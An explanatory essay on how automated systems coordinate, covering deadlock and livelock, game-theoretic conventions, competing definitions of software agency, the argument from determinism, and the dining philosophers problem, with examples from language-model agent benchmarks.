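# Fixed-rule software and self-organising agents: how automated systems coordinate

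## Coordination, rules and policies

Computer programs that share a task or a resource have to coordinate, much as people do, but most of them do it by rules that somebody wrote beforehand. Imagine several people standing on both sides of a workbench, with a hammer at one end and a drill at the other. Everybody needs both tools to finish a job. Somebody says "you go first", and within seconds the group has an order of turns. Programs in their place might all run the same code: take the tool on your left, wait for the one on your right, use both, put both down. "Left" means the hammer on one side of the bench and the drill on the other, so one program can pick up the hammer while one across from it picks up the drill. Each then waits for the tool that the other is holding. Computer scientists call this a deadlock, and it can last for ever because the code contains no step for getting out of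 it.

The people did not need a better rule for picking up tools, since they could make one up on the spot and drop it the next day if it worked badly. How much of that ability automated systems have depends partly on how one defines "rule" and "coordination".

### Processes, protocols and policies

A program on a disk does nothing until the operating system loads and starts it, which makes it a process. *The Abstraction* (Arpaci-Dusseau and Arpaci-Dusseau, 2019) defines a process simply as a running program. Its state consists of the contents of its memory, the values in the processor's registers (one of which holds the address of the next instruction) and the files it has open. In the paper's simplified model, a process is running, ready to run, or blocked. A blocked process cannot continue until some event occurs, such as the arrival of data it requested from a disk, and the operating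 system meanwhile gives the processor to another process. The programs at the workbench are blocked in this sense, and each is waiting for an event that only another blocked program could cause.

Halpern and Moses (2003), in *Using Counterfactuals in Knowledge-Based Programming*, set out a slightly more abstract vocabulary for groups of processes. At any moment each process *i* is in some local state ℓᵢ. The global state (ℓₑ, ℓ₁, …, ℓₙ) consists of the environment's state ℓₑ and the local states of all the processes. A protocol is a function that maps each local state to the nonempty set of actions a process may perform in that state. If the set always has exactly one member, the protocol is deterministic, and the same local state always leads to the same action. (Network engineers also use "protocol" for the format and order of the messages that machines exchange.) Because the function's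 only input is the local state, a process can act on a fact about its neighbours only if something, usually a message, has added that fact to its local state.

Halpern and Moses give an example in which a sender wants to get one bit, a 0 or a 1, to a receiver over a line that may lose messages. The sender transmits the bit in every round until an acknowledgement arrives, then stops. The receiver starts acknowledging in the round after the bit arrives and continues in every round after that. This protocol is sensible on an unreliable line. If the line never loses messages but takes five rounds to deliver each one, a single transmission would be enough. The sender still transmits the bit ten times, because the bit and the first acknowledgement each take five rounds to arrive.

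This waste can be avoided. A sender that stops once it knows the bit has arrived transmits five times. Halpern and Moses construct a subtler program, under which the sender stops once it believes the bit will arrive even if it sends nothing more, and so transmits only once. The designers make these improvements, using what they know about the line, while the sender executes whatever protocol it has.

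Researchers use the term policy for much the same sort of mapping in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour from rewards. A policy maps what an agent has observed to an action, or to the probabilities of its possible actions. A person can write a policy by hand, or training on data or rewards can produce one, which is then called a learned policy. Either sort is a fixed rule if it stays the same while the system runs. An agent with a fixed rule can still behave differently as its observations change. The sender, for example, behaves differently after the acknowledgement arrives, but it follows the same rule throughout.

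### Coordination as the management of dependencies

"Coordination" is a looser word than any of these. In *Toward an Interdisciplinary Theory of Coordination*, Malone and Crowston (1991) began with "the act of working together", which is close to ordinary usage but not much help in analysis. In *The Interdisciplinary Study of Coordination*, Malone and Crowston (1993) defined it more usefully as managing dependencies between activities. Where no activity depends on another, there is nothing to coordinate. The definition covers rivals as well as partners, since people with conflicting interests may depend heavily on each other.

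It is mainly useful for sorting coordination problems by the kind of dependency behind them, whoever or whatever does the work. The following cases all come from Malone and Crowston's discussion.

| Dependency | Among people | Among computer processes |
|---|---|---|
| Shared resource | Three workers in a job shop need the same machine | Several processes need the same processor and memory |
| Producer and consumer | An engineer cannot plan how to manufacture a car part until the designer's drawing arrives | One process uses data that another produces, with a buffer between them in case one runs faster |
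| Simultaneity | Colleagues must find an hour when all of them can meet | Two processes must not update one bank balance at the same time, or one deposit may overwrite the other |
| Task and subtask | A manager divides a goal into tasks and delegates them | A programmer, or a planning program, breaks a goal into elementary steps |

There are usually several ways to manage a dependency. The three workers could use the machine in order of arrival, keep to time slots, let a manager settle each clash, or bid for it. Malone and Crowston summarise an analysis by Malone and Smith of how to assign tasks to specialised workers or processors. In a centralised scheme, everyone reports to one decision-maker, who hands out the work. In a decentralised market, whoever has a task announces it to all the candidates, collects their bids and picks a winner. The centralised schemes needed fewer messages to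 coordinate the work, but they were more vulnerable than the markets when processors failed. The better arrangement therefore depends on circumstances, such as how often machines break down, and a group that cannot switch will be worse off when circumstances change.

Malone and Crowston suggested in 1991 that a general model might cover coordination among both people and programs, with different values for incentives, cognitive capacities and the resources needed to communicate, much as aerodynamics covers both birds and airplanes. In 1993 they put more weight on incentives. A program module's incentives are usually easy to describe and wholly under a programmer's control, while people's are often extremely complicated. That was a fair description of the software of the time, and it fits an operating system better than a model whose behaviour came from training. Malone and Crowston also observed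 that computer systems usually start from a given goal, whereas several people may notice that what they are already doing could, with small additions, serve a new one.

This last difference is hard to express as a parameter. Two groups could have the same incentives, intelligence and ease of communication, and still differ in whether their members may replace the scheme they work under.

### Two small games

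Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps show more precisely what a change of scheme can accomplish. In a two-person version of the workbench example, A and B each need both the hammer and the drill, and they may not speak. Each decides which tool to reach for first. If both reach for the same tool, one of them gets it, takes the second tool and finishes while the other waits, and then the other has a turn. If they reach for different tools, each holds one and neither can work. A finished job scores 1 and an unfinished one scores 0; the short wait is ignored. In each cell, A's payoff comes first.

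| | B: hammer first | B: drill first |
|---|---|---|
| **A: hammer first** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A: drill first** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a coordination game with two equally good outcomes. Both are Nash equilibria, meaning combinations of choices in which no player could gain by changing only their own choice. If both players choose the hammer and A then switches to the drill, A's payoff falls from 1 to 0, and the same happens to B if B switches instead.

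In a third equilibrium, the players choose at random. Suppose B reaches for the hammer with probability *p*. Then A's expected payoff is *p* from reaching for the hammer and 1 − *p* from reaching for the drill. At *p* = ½ these are equal, so A has no reason to prefer either tool. If A also chooses by tossing a coin, B has no reason to prefer either tool. Each player's expected payoff is then ½, which is half of what they would get by agreeing, but better than the left-hand rule, which always gives zero to people on opposite sides of the bench.

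The table gives the players no reason to prefer the hammer over the drill. They lack a convention, which is one of several workable ways of acting that a group follows because its members expect each other to. In this case, they can establish one just by talking. Once A has said "hammer first" and B has heard it, both do best by sticking to it.

Communication has less effect in the second game. A and B have finished with the tools, and each can either clean and recharge them for the next job (cooperate) or leave that to the other (defect).

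| | B: cooperate | B: defect |
|---|---|---|
| **A: cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A: defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A therefore gets more by defecting whatever B does, and the same is true for B. The only equilibrium is the cell where both defect and get 1 each, although both would prefer the cell where they get 3 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two suspects whom the police question separately. A promise to cooperate does not help if the game is played once and nothing enforces the promise, because a player who expects the other to cooperate still gets 5 instead of 3 by defecting.

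The group could instead adopt a rule that charges a fine *f* to anyone who defects, making the defector's payoffs 5 − *f* and 1 − *f*. If *f* is greater than 2, cooperating is the better choice whatever the other player does, because 5 − *f* is less than 3 and 1 − *f* is less than 0. Both players then cooperate and nobody pays the fine. For this to work, someone has to notice defections and be able to collect. The original table offers only cooperation and defection, so the players can introduce the fine only if they are able to change the game.

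Many real cases have more than two players. In a common-pool resource, such as a fishery or groundwater, it is hard to keep new users out, and whatever one user takes is no longer available to the others. If all users take what suits them, they can ruin the resource for everyone, as in a prisoner's dilemma with many players. But the political scientist Elinor Ostrom documented communities that avoided this by making their own rules.

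### Language-model agents

A large language model is a program trained on a great deal of text to continue or answer the text it receives. By itself it only produces text. A language-model agent is such a model run in a loop, with tools and memory, so that it can carry out tasks. The model receives the task and a record of what has happened so far, and writes a request, for example to search some files or run a test. Ordinary software executes the request and adds the result to the record, which the model reads before writing its next request. This repeats until the task is done or the loop reaches a limit.

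*Building effective agents*, a developer guide from Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, distinguishes workflows from agents. In a workflow, a programmer's code sets the order of the steps and the model carries them out. In an agent, the model directs the process and chooses its tools. The guide recommends workflows for well-defined tasks, where they are more predictable, and agents for tasks where the number of steps can't be predicted.

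Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) describes five ways to connect several agents. One agent may produce work that a second agent checks and sends back. A lead agent may hand out bounded subtasks and assemble the results. Longer-lived workers may take tasks from a common queue. Agents may also publish messages that a router passes to the agents subscribed to the topic. In the loosest design, every agent reads from and writes to one shared store, and there is no coordinator.

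The same dependencies arise in these systems. Two workers may edit the same file, which is the bank-balance problem again, and Anthropic points to the usual engineering solutions of locks, version control and dividing up the files. Another failure looks like the reverse of a deadlock, because the agents stay busy without making progress. One agent writes a finding into the shared store, a second responds to it, and the first responds to the response. Locks do not prevent this, so the designers have to build in a stopping condition.

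### What the participants can change

A group's coordination arrangement consists of the roles, order of action, communication channels and rules by which it coordinates. People at a workbench can change any of these by talking, while Halpern and Moses's sender can change none of them. Language-model agents fall somewhere in between.

*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) placed five copies of a language model in a ring, with one fork between each pair of neighbours. Each agent needed both adjacent forks to eat. If all of them had followed a deterministic rule of taking the left fork first, they would have deadlocked at the first step. When the agents acted simultaneously without exchanging messages, the share of runs that ended in deadlock ranged from 25% for GPT-5.2 to 90% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Letting the Gemini agents exchange one round of messages before each move made hardly any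 difference (87%), but with three rounds, none of 20 runs deadlocked.

These models are well behind current ones, so the percentages are a poor guide to what agents can do today. The way decisions were divided between the agents and the experimenters is more instructive. With enough discussion, the agents could agree on who would reach for what. But the experimenters set the number of rounds of discussion and whether agents moved simultaneously or in turn, and an agent that would have benefited from more rounds had no way to get them.

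Something similar is true of a working product, Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code. The company's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* documents an experimental feature in which a lead agent starts several teammates and draws up a shared task list. Teammates can message each other directly and pick a new task when they finish one, so they have some say in who does what. But they choose within rules that Anthropic's programmers wrote. If two teammates claim the same task at once, a file lock ensures that only one gets it, and the software keeps a task closed until the tasks it depends on are complete.

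The question is therefore which parts of a coordination arrangement the participants themselves can change. Knowing whether a system is automated, whether its agents can communicate, or whether it learned its policies is not enough to answer it. Each part has to be considered separately, since a system may let its members decide how to divide up the work but not let them change the order in which they act or the rule that settles their disputes.

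## What distinguishes an agent from a program

The usual definitions of "agent" do not require adaptation, though people sometimes distinguish software from human groups by saying that programs follow fixed rules while agents adapt. Computer scientists have disagreed since at least the 1990s about which programs count as agents, and several of their definitions include systems that never change. Philosophers tend to require more. Facal (2026) observes in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* that AI researchers often describe agents without presupposing subjectivity or any robust moral responsibility.

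### Payroll programs, spell checkers and thermostats

Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, compared ten definitions of an agent then in use and found no general agreement. One of the broadest, from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook, counted a thing as an agent if one could regard it as sensing its environment and doing something to it in return. Franklin and Graesser pointed out that this could cover every program, because one can call the source of a program's input its environment and count reading input as sensing and producing output as acting.

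Their own definition of an autonomous agent adds conditions. The agent is a system "situated within and a part of an environment", so whether something is an agent depends on where it is. A robot whose only sensors are cameras stops being an agent in a dark room. The agent senses its environment and acts on it without anyone feeding it input or interpreting its output. It does this over time, instead of running once and stopping. It acts "in pursuit of its own agenda", although that agenda may come from evolution or, for software, from a designer. Finally, its actions affect what it senses later.

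A payroll program reads hours and rates of pay and writes out payments. Franklin and Graesser allow that one could call this sensing and acting, but they say the program is not an agent because its output does not normally affect its later input, and because it runs once and then does nothing until somebody calls it again. These reasons are a little weaker than they look, since a payroll program could start itself on the last day of every month, and one that keeps running totals for the tax year reads in December what it wrote in November. Franklin and Graesser expected their definition to fail in borderline cases, and this is probably one of them.

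Whether a spell checker is an agent depends on how it runs. One that a writer runs on a finished document is typically not an agent, for the same reasons as the payroll program, but one that monitors the text and corrects mistakes as the writer types might well be. Both could use the same dictionary and the same rule for matching words, so a program can become an agent without changing the rule it follows.

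A thermostat meets every condition of Franklin and Graesser's definition. It is part of a room, it senses the temperature and switches the heating, it does so for as long as it has power, its agenda is the temperature set on the dial, and the heating affects its next reading. Franklin and Graesser accepted this result, and the same one for bacteria, and conceded that their class of agents was too large to be useful as it stood. They proposed narrowing it by adding properties for particular purposes. Every agent in their scheme is reactive, autonomous, goal-oriented and continuous in time. Learning, which they define as changing one's behaviour because of previous experience, is optional, as is the ability to move from one machine to another. The definition therefore separates agents from ordinary programs by how they are connected to their surroundings, and it gives no reason to expect an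 agent to be more adaptable than an ordinary program.

Other authors have tried to define agency so that a thermostat doesn't qualify. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) classes it as a "delegated system" instead of a delegated agent, because it senses the effects of its own switching but cannot revise anything in response. In *Three Paradigms of Rational Agency*, Barnard and Simon (2003) distinguish broad and narrow senses of "agent". In the broad sense, an agent is anything that helps explain a change in some system, which includes glaciers and forest fires. In the narrow sense, an agent can pursue a goal, so it must be able to represent that goal. This excludes glaciers, but a thermostat's setting of 20 degrees could count as a represented goal, and Barnard and Simon list devices with autonomous control systems among the possible narrow agents. Requiring revision therefore excludes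 the thermostat more clearly than requiring a goal does.

### Autonomy without adaptation

In *Intelligent agents*, Wooldridge and Jennings (1995) proposed four properties for what they called a weak notion of agency. An agent has autonomy, meaning that it operates without direct intervention by humans or others and has some control over its actions and internal state. It has social ability, meaning that it interacts with other agents through some kind of communication language. It is reactive, responding in good time to changes around it, and pro-active, taking the initiative in pursuit of goals.

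A thermostat has no language and shows little initiative. Halpern and Moses's sender fits the four properties better. It runs without intervention, exchanges messages, keeps retransmitting its bit unprompted, and stops when the acknowledgement arrives, though it is debatable whether a single bit and its acknowledgement amount to a language. The four properties do not include learning, so a program could have all of them while following a rule that never changes.

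Wooldridge and Jennings also describe a stronger notion, in which researchers conceive of an agent in terms usually applied to people, such as knowledge, belief, intention and obligation. They discuss the computer scientist Yoav Shoham's example of a light switch. It is coherent to describe the switch as a very cooperative agent that passes current whenever it believes we want it to, and to describe flicking it as our way of telling it what we want. But nobody gains anything from this description, because we already have a simpler, mechanical one. Talk of beliefs becomes useful when the mechanism is too complicated to reason about directly. Its usefulness therefore depends on how well the observer can follow the mechanism, and it is a poor guide to whether the mechanism can change its own rules.

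In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) proposed three criteria for agenthood. A system is interactive if it responds to a stimulus by changing its state, autonomous if it can change its state without a stimulus, and adaptable if it can change the "transition rules" by which its state changes. A traffic light that turns green when a pedestrian presses a button is interactive. If it also turns green every sixty seconds on an empty street, it is autonomous in this rather thin sense. To be adaptable, it would have to change its timings in response to the traffic it had met. Separating these criteria is helpful because people who call a machine "autonomous" usually leave it unclear whether the machine merely runs unattended or also revises what it does.

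Floridi and Sanders apply these criteria at a "level of abstraction", the set of features that an observer has chosen to look at. MENACE, a machine for playing noughts and crosses that Donald Michie described in 1961, shows how much depends on that choice. It consists of 304 matchboxes, one for each position in which it may have to move (positions that differ only by rotation or reflection share a box). Each box holds coloured beads, with one colour for each legal move. The operator opens the box for the current position, draws a bead at random and plays the corresponding move. After the game, the operator adjusts every box used, leaving the drawn bead out permanently after a loss, returning it with one more of the same colour after a draw, or returning it with three more after a win.

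Suppose a box holds two red beads and two green ones, so the chance of drawing red is ½. If MENACE draws red and loses, one red bead is removed and the chance of red falls to ⅓. If it then draws green from the same box and wins, three green beads are added and the chance of red falls to ⅙. Over many games, MENACE loses less often.

An observer who watches one game of MENACE cannot tell that anything is changing. One who watches a long series sees it improve, and would say that its rule for choosing moves has changed. One who can also see the boxes and read the operator's instructions will notice that the instructions stay the same from the first game to the last, and that only the numbers of beads differ. If the beads are part of the machine's state, its transition rule has stayed constant, and MENACE is not adaptable.

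Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that whether a system is adaptive generally depends on how one describes it. A policy that maps each input to an action is adaptive if any change in output counts as adapting, but it can also be described as fixed because it always gives the same output for the same input. They cite Lotfi Zadeh, who wrote in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something, so the useful question is what it is adaptive to. They think the boundary of the agent is also a matter of choice.

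Figà-Talamanca's objection to Floridi and Sanders, in *From AI to Octopi and Back*, also concerns the boundary. About three fifths of an octopus's nervous system is in its tentacles, and a severed tentacle keeps its reflexes for up to three hours. Figà-Talamanca argues that a tentacle meets all three criteria, yet its movements make sense only as part of the whole octopus, just as AI systems make sense only together with the people and organisations around them. Floridi and Sanders could perhaps accept the tentacle as an agent at some level of abstraction. But where the boundary is drawn has practical consequences for questions about coordination. A team of programs may follow rules that never change while the programs run, and still behave differently every month because a programmer rewrites the rules. Whether the team itself adapts depends on whether the programmer counts as part of it.

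### Three questions about a rule

Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, faced a similar difficulty with "machine" and "think". In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing considered it absurd to settle whether machines can think by surveying how people use the words, and replaced the question with another. "Is it fixed or adaptive?" also needs replacing, since it runs together at least three questions:

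1. Where did the rule come from?
2. Does the rule change while the system runs?
3. Can the agent alter its group's coordination arrangement?

The question about change needs some care, given what happened with MENACE. Let *oₜ* be what a system observes at time *t*, *mₜ* whatever it has stored in memory, and *aₜ* its action. Many systems then have the form

*aₜ* = *f*(*oₜ*, *mₜ*), *mₜ₊₁* = *g*(*oₜ*, *aₜ*, *mₜ*).

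The function *f* chooses the action and *g* rewrites the memory, *m*. Even if both functions always stay the same, the system's response to an observation *o* is *f*(*o*, *m*), which can change whenever *m* does. In MENACE, *o* is the board (or, at the end of a game, the result), *m* is the contents of the boxes and a record of which boxes the game has used, and the operator's instructions supply *f* and *g*. Observers who agree on every fact about the machine will call it fixed if they treat *m* as another input and adaptive if they treat *m* as part of the rule.

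For coordination, it is more useful to count the memory as part of the rule and ask how far experience can change that rule. By this standard, even Halpern and Moses's sender adapts slightly. When it hears nothing, it transmits again if the acknowledgement has not yet arrived, and stays silent if it has. But it can only switch between these two behaviours, and its designers wrote both. MENACE's boxes can reach an enormous number of states, and Michie did not have to work out in advance which would play well.

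Some recent language-model agents have a similar but much richer memory. The agent in *Continual Enterprise World Model Discovery in Dynamic Systems* (2026) has to find out how a company's record system behaves. It edits a field, such as the quantity on an order line, and looks for changes it did not make. If the line's total has also changed, a rule probably links the two fields. The agent stores each rule as a pair (*c*, *e*), where *c* is a condition to test and *e* is the change that follows. It can add, refine or retire rules as the record system changes, while the language model's weights, the numbers produced by training, stay the same.

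The following table applies the three questions to five systems.

| System | Where did its rule come from? | Does the rule change while it runs? | Can it alter the coordination arrangement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | An engineer; the occupant sets the temperature | No | No |
| Network protocol, such as the sender's | Its designers | Hardly: it switches once, from sending to silence | No |
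| Trained network with frozen weights and no memory | Training, on data or rewards that people chose | No | Only if the people who deploy it connect its outputs to something that does so |
| Language-model agent with memory | Training, instructions that people wrote, and notes that the agent wrote | The weights do not; the notes do | In part: it may be able to choose tasks or agree on turns, but usually not change the software that connects the agents |
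| Human committee | Its members, their predecessors, and any charter or law above them | Yes | Usually, within the limits of its charter |

Whether a person wrote a system's rules, whether it learns in use, and whether it can change roles are separate questions. A person wrote MENACE's instructions by hand, yet it improves with experience. A neural network gets its weights from training, but once in use it may learn no more than a thermostat does. MENACE learns, but it cannot propose that the other player should start. A program that does not learn can still change roles if it follows a fixed rule that the machine with the lowest number takes over whenever the coordinator has been silent for ten seconds.

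The frozen network is hard to classify under definitions of agency that depend on adaptation. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent roughly as a system whose policy would change if its actions had different effects. A thermostat by itself fails this test, because if someone connected it to a cooler instead of a heater, it would still switch the cooler on in a cold room. A frozen network with no memory fails in the same way if the effects of its actions change after training. The network and its training, taken together, may pass, since retraining in the altered world could produce another policy.

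Language-model agents can write plans that nobody gave them, and Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, bases the difference between programs and agents on this ability. Foster's example of a program is an operator in Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. The operator compares the actual state of the machines with the desired one and, if they differ, applies a known series of corrections. It can run unattended for months, but a developer fixed its policy before deployment. An agent, in Foster's sense, generates a course of action while it runs, from its goal, its observations and its memory. It uses tools without being given a complete model of their effects.

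Foster acknowledges that a large model is a fixed function when it is in use, so a fixed function can produce a plan that did not exist when its designers finished their work. Foster places programs and agents on a continuum from fixed procedures, through adjustable policies and planners, to open-ended generation. The difference matters in practice because engineers can examine a fixed policy before deployment, but if the agent will generate its policy later, they can examine only the generator. Foster's definition also requires memory and the pursuit of goals across interactions, so a language model that answers each prompt afresh is not an agent.

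Being an agent does not guarantee a program any control over how it coordinates with others. Franklin and Graesser describe Sumpy, a program that looks after a Unix file system. One part wanders through the directories, others compress and back up files, and another puts the program to sleep when the computer is busy. They count each part as an agent, although some parts can suppress the actions of others. They argue that a suppressed part is still autonomous, just as people remain autonomous in an elevator or a prison cell, although they cannot go where they like. That seems a fair defence of the word "autonomous", but prisoners can petition for a transfer, and nothing in the description of Sumpy suggests that its parts can renegotiate which of them gives way.

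### The argument from determinism

Some people would say that this whole discussion is too generous to software, because a program cannot really adapt at all. Their argument is short:

1. Programs are deterministic.
2. What is deterministic cannot adapt.
3. Therefore programs cannot adapt.

A system is deterministic if the same starting state and the same inputs always lead to the same behaviour.

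Many programs are deterministic, but not all. A program can draw random numbers from a physical source, such as electrical noise, and then the same inputs may lead to different actions. When several processes run at once, the order of their steps can also vary from one run to the next. More often, programs use pseudo-random numbers, which look random but don't make a program non-deterministic, because they repeat exactly if the generator starts from the same value.

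This refutes the argument as it stands, but it does not show that programs can adapt. Tossing coins works better than the left-hand rule at the workbench, but a program that tosses a coin every time has no more information on its hundredth toss than on its first, and nobody would say that it had adapted. Someone who believes that programs cannot adapt could drop the word "deterministic" and argue that nothing that follows fixed instructions can adapt, whether or not it uses randomness.

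More importantly, a deterministic system can adapt, as MENACE shows. Suppose a computer simulates the boxes and replaces the operator's random draw with a pseudo-random one from a known starting value. The simulation is now deterministic, so if it starts again and the opponent replies with the same moves, every bead will end up in the same box as before. It can still learn to lose less. Against a different opponent, the beads will end up elsewhere, because what it learns depends on the games it has played. A fixed learning procedure is therefore enough for a program to adapt while running, since it lets experience change the program's behaviour.

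To say that MENACE did not really adapt because its instructions never changed is to use "adapt" in a stricter sense, in which a system adapts only if it changes in some way that its rules and history do not already determine. Deterministic programs cannot adapt in that sense, but this is true only by definition. It gives no reason to think that such a program could not get better at a task, or learn from failures that its team should take turns.

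The stricter sense is also hard to apply to people, since it is disputed whether human behaviour is deterministic. If it is, nobody at the workbench has ever adapted either, even though they agreed on an order of turns. If it is not, that alone does not explain how they coordinated, because a program with a physical source of random numbers is not deterministic either and may learn nothing. Their ability to notice the problem, talk about it and change what they did helped them coordinate. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) similarly reserves "agency" for deliberation with a model of the world, and distinguishes this from the looser sense in which some AI researchers call thermostats agents.

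Some philosophers think that agency requires indeterminism. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024) discusses Helen Steward, who defends the view that "agency itself is incompatible with determinism" and extends it to most animals, if not all. Most who hold this view reason that since humans exist and have agency, the world cannot be fully determined. Other philosophers think that agency and determinism are compatible. This very old dispute concerns whether anything is really up to an agent. Even if Steward is right that nothing is ever up to a deterministic machine, the beads for the better moves would still accumulate in MENACE's boxes.

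The argument is partly right, because a program can change only what its instructions and permissions let it change. No bead in MENACE stands for "stop removing beads after a loss" or "let us play chess instead". In *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008) distinguish agents by whether the table that controls them is unmodifiable, modifiable or fully modifiable. They also separate the user's view of a system from the designer's, since only the designer can see which kind of table it has. They argue that designers bear full responsibility for an agent with an unmodifiable table, and keep strong responsibility even if the agent can modify all of it. The designer decides how much of the table the system can write to, and a deterministic program may be able to write to all of it or none.

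### What "limited agency" can mean

Saying that a program has "limited agency" is defensible if the limits are stated, but not if the phrase means that programs, by their nature, can only repeat themselves. A thermostat regulates a room's temperature but cannot change how it does so. MENACE changes its choice of moves but not its method of changing them. The agent that studies record systems works in two stages chosen by the researchers: it revises its stored rules during a period of discovery, then has to answer questions from the finished set without experimenting further.

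A single scale of agency would hide most of these differences. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) proposes degrees of "agenticness", though it bases them on several characteristics, including learning, goal-directed behaviour and autonomy. Dung (2025), in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, prefers a profile that records how goal-directed and autonomous a system is, and how far it can affect the world directly, plan for the long term and act for reasons. A profile can show that MENACE learns but makes no long-term plans, or that a language model can write an elaborate plan yet lack the means to carry it out. To describe coordination, the profile would also need to record which parts of the arrangement the system can change. The ability to choose its own goals is separate, since an agent could have wide control over the division of work while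 somebody else sets the goal.

Limits also differ in how they are enforced. Foster distinguishes capability from authority, because being able to delete a database does not give an agent permission to do so for every purpose. Suppose that several agents keep their team's rules in a file. The operating system can prevent them from changing the rules by denying them write access, whereas an instruction to leave the file alone works only if they follow it.

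## Why identical fixed rules can deadlock

The deadlock at the workbench is a small version of the dining philosophers problem, which the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra devised in 1965. Five philosophers sit at a round table with one fork between each pair of neighbours. They alternate between thinking and eating, and the dish in Dijkstra's *Hierarchical Ordering of Sequential Processes* (1972) is a kind of spaghetti that takes two forks to eat. Each philosopher stands for a process, and each fork for something only one process can use at a time, such as a file that a process is changing.

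### Waiting for ever and retrying for ever

The philosophers are numbered 0 to 4. Philosopher *i* has fork *i* on the left and fork *i* + 1 on the right, except for philosopher 4, whose right-hand fork is fork 0. All five run the same program: think, take the left fork (waiting if somebody has it), take the right fork (waiting if somebody has it), eat, and put both forks down. Suppose they all get hungry together, and the computer runs one step of each program in turn.

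| Step | Action | Fork still needed | Who will hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Philosopher 0 takes fork 0 | 1 | Philosopher 1 |
| 2 | Philosopher 1 takes fork 1 | 2 | Philosopher 2 |
| 3 | Philosopher 2 takes fork 2 | 3 | Philosopher 3 |
| 4 | Philosopher 3 takes fork 3 | 4 | Philosopher 4 |
| 5 | Philosopher 4 takes fork 4 | 0 | Philosopher 0 |

After step 5 there are no forks on the table. Everyone is waiting for a neighbour to put one down, but the program doesn't let anyone put a fork down before eating.

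If philosopher 0 had run two steps before anyone else moved, it would have taken forks 0 and 1 and eaten. The program can therefore work for a long time before it fails. Crockford points out in *Satan Comes to Dinner in E* that random thinking times make deadlock rarer but don't prevent it. He adds that an occasional deadlock is in some ways worse than a frequent one, because it is harder to reproduce and fix.

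A University of Illinois coursebook lists four conditions that must all hold for a deadlock. Only one process can use a resource at a time, processes keep the resources they have while they wait for more, nothing can take those resources away, and each process in a circle waits for the next. An obvious remedy is to stop processes from holding resources while they wait. A philosopher who finds the right fork taken could put the left one down, wait a second and try again.

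Putting the left fork down and trying again doesn't help if the philosophers act in step. All five take their left forks, find their right forks taken, put their left forks down, wait a second, and take their left forks again. Computer scientists call this a livelock. It is harder to detect than a deadlock because every process appears to be working. On a real computer, small differences in timing would probably let somebody eat eventually, but the rule doesn't guarantee it.

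Agents can avoid deadlock and still get nothing done. In *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers*, Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026) ran five copies of a language model at the table for five rounds, with 30 runs for each model. Copies of Mistral-Small 24B, a fairly small model, deadlocked in 17% of runs and never ate in any run. GPT-5.4 deadlocked in 53% of runs but averaged about 1.4 meals per run, and Claude Opus 4.7 deadlocked in 10% and averaged about 2.6. Mistral still scored 0.83 and GPT-5.4 only 0.45, because the scoring formula included a large bonus for avoiding deadlock whether or not anybody ate.

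### Why no cleverer program will do

Perhaps somebody could write a better program for all five philosophers to run. Lehmann and Rabin (1981), in *On the Advantages of Free Choice*, proved that nobody can, given the following assumptions:

- The philosophers run the same program and start in the same state, and the forks start alike too.
- The program is deterministic.
- There is no central process or memory, and the philosophers do not communicate directly. Each fork is a memory cell that only the two philosophers beside it can read or change.
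- The program has to work whatever order the philosophers get their turns in.

Deadlock here means any case in which somebody is hungry and nobody ever eats again. This is broader than the usual definition because it includes endless retrying.

The proof uses one particular schedule, in which each philosopher takes a single step, in order round the table, and then the round repeats. Lehmann and Rabin published only an outline, but the details are easy to fill in:

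1. Suppose that at the start of a round all the philosophers are in the same state and all the forks are in the same condition (all free, say, or all in the hand of the philosopher to their right). This is true of the first round by assumption.
2. Since the program is deterministic, all the philosophers are about to take the same step, such as "take the left fork if it is free".
3. A step involves at most one fork, and it is on the same side for everyone. The five left-hand forks are five different forks, so no philosopher comes to a fork that somebody else has already changed in this round. They all find the same thing.
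4. They therefore all make the same change and move to the same new state. The round ends, as it began, with everyone alike.
5. The same reasoning applies to every later round. A philosopher who began eating during a round would still be eating when it ended, since each takes only one step per round. All five would then be eating, which is impossible because neighbours share a fork. So nobody ever eats.

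With two philosophers instead of five, this is the workbench.

The proof still holds if the philosophers change their behaviour over time. Suppose each one recorded its failed attempts and used the record to revise its method. The record would be part of its state, so under this schedule all five would fail in the same way, write the same record and make the same revision. Pseudo-random numbers would not help if every generator started from the same value. Adapting while running therefore does not protect against this kind of deadlock, which arises because the philosophers are alike.

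Chandy and Misra explain in *The Drinking Philosophers Problem* (1984) that a deterministic method can favour one process over another only by using some difference between them. If the processes don't differ, someone has to introduce a difference or let chance decide.

### Numbers, precedence and arbiters

One simple remedy is for every philosopher to take the lower-numbered of their two forks first. Philosophers 0 to 3 still begin with the left fork, but philosopher 4, who sits between forks 4 and 0, begins with the right. A deadlock would require a circle of philosophers, each holding one fork and waiting for a higher-numbered one held by the next. The fork numbers would have to rise all the way round the circle and also return to the first number, which is impossible. All the philosophers can run the same program, since only the numbers they read are different.

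Somebody has to assign those numbers. The Illinois coursebook notes that this requires knowing all the resources in advance, or making sure everyone still agrees on the order as new resources arrive. A fixed order can also be unfair, because it may settle the same conflict the same way every time.

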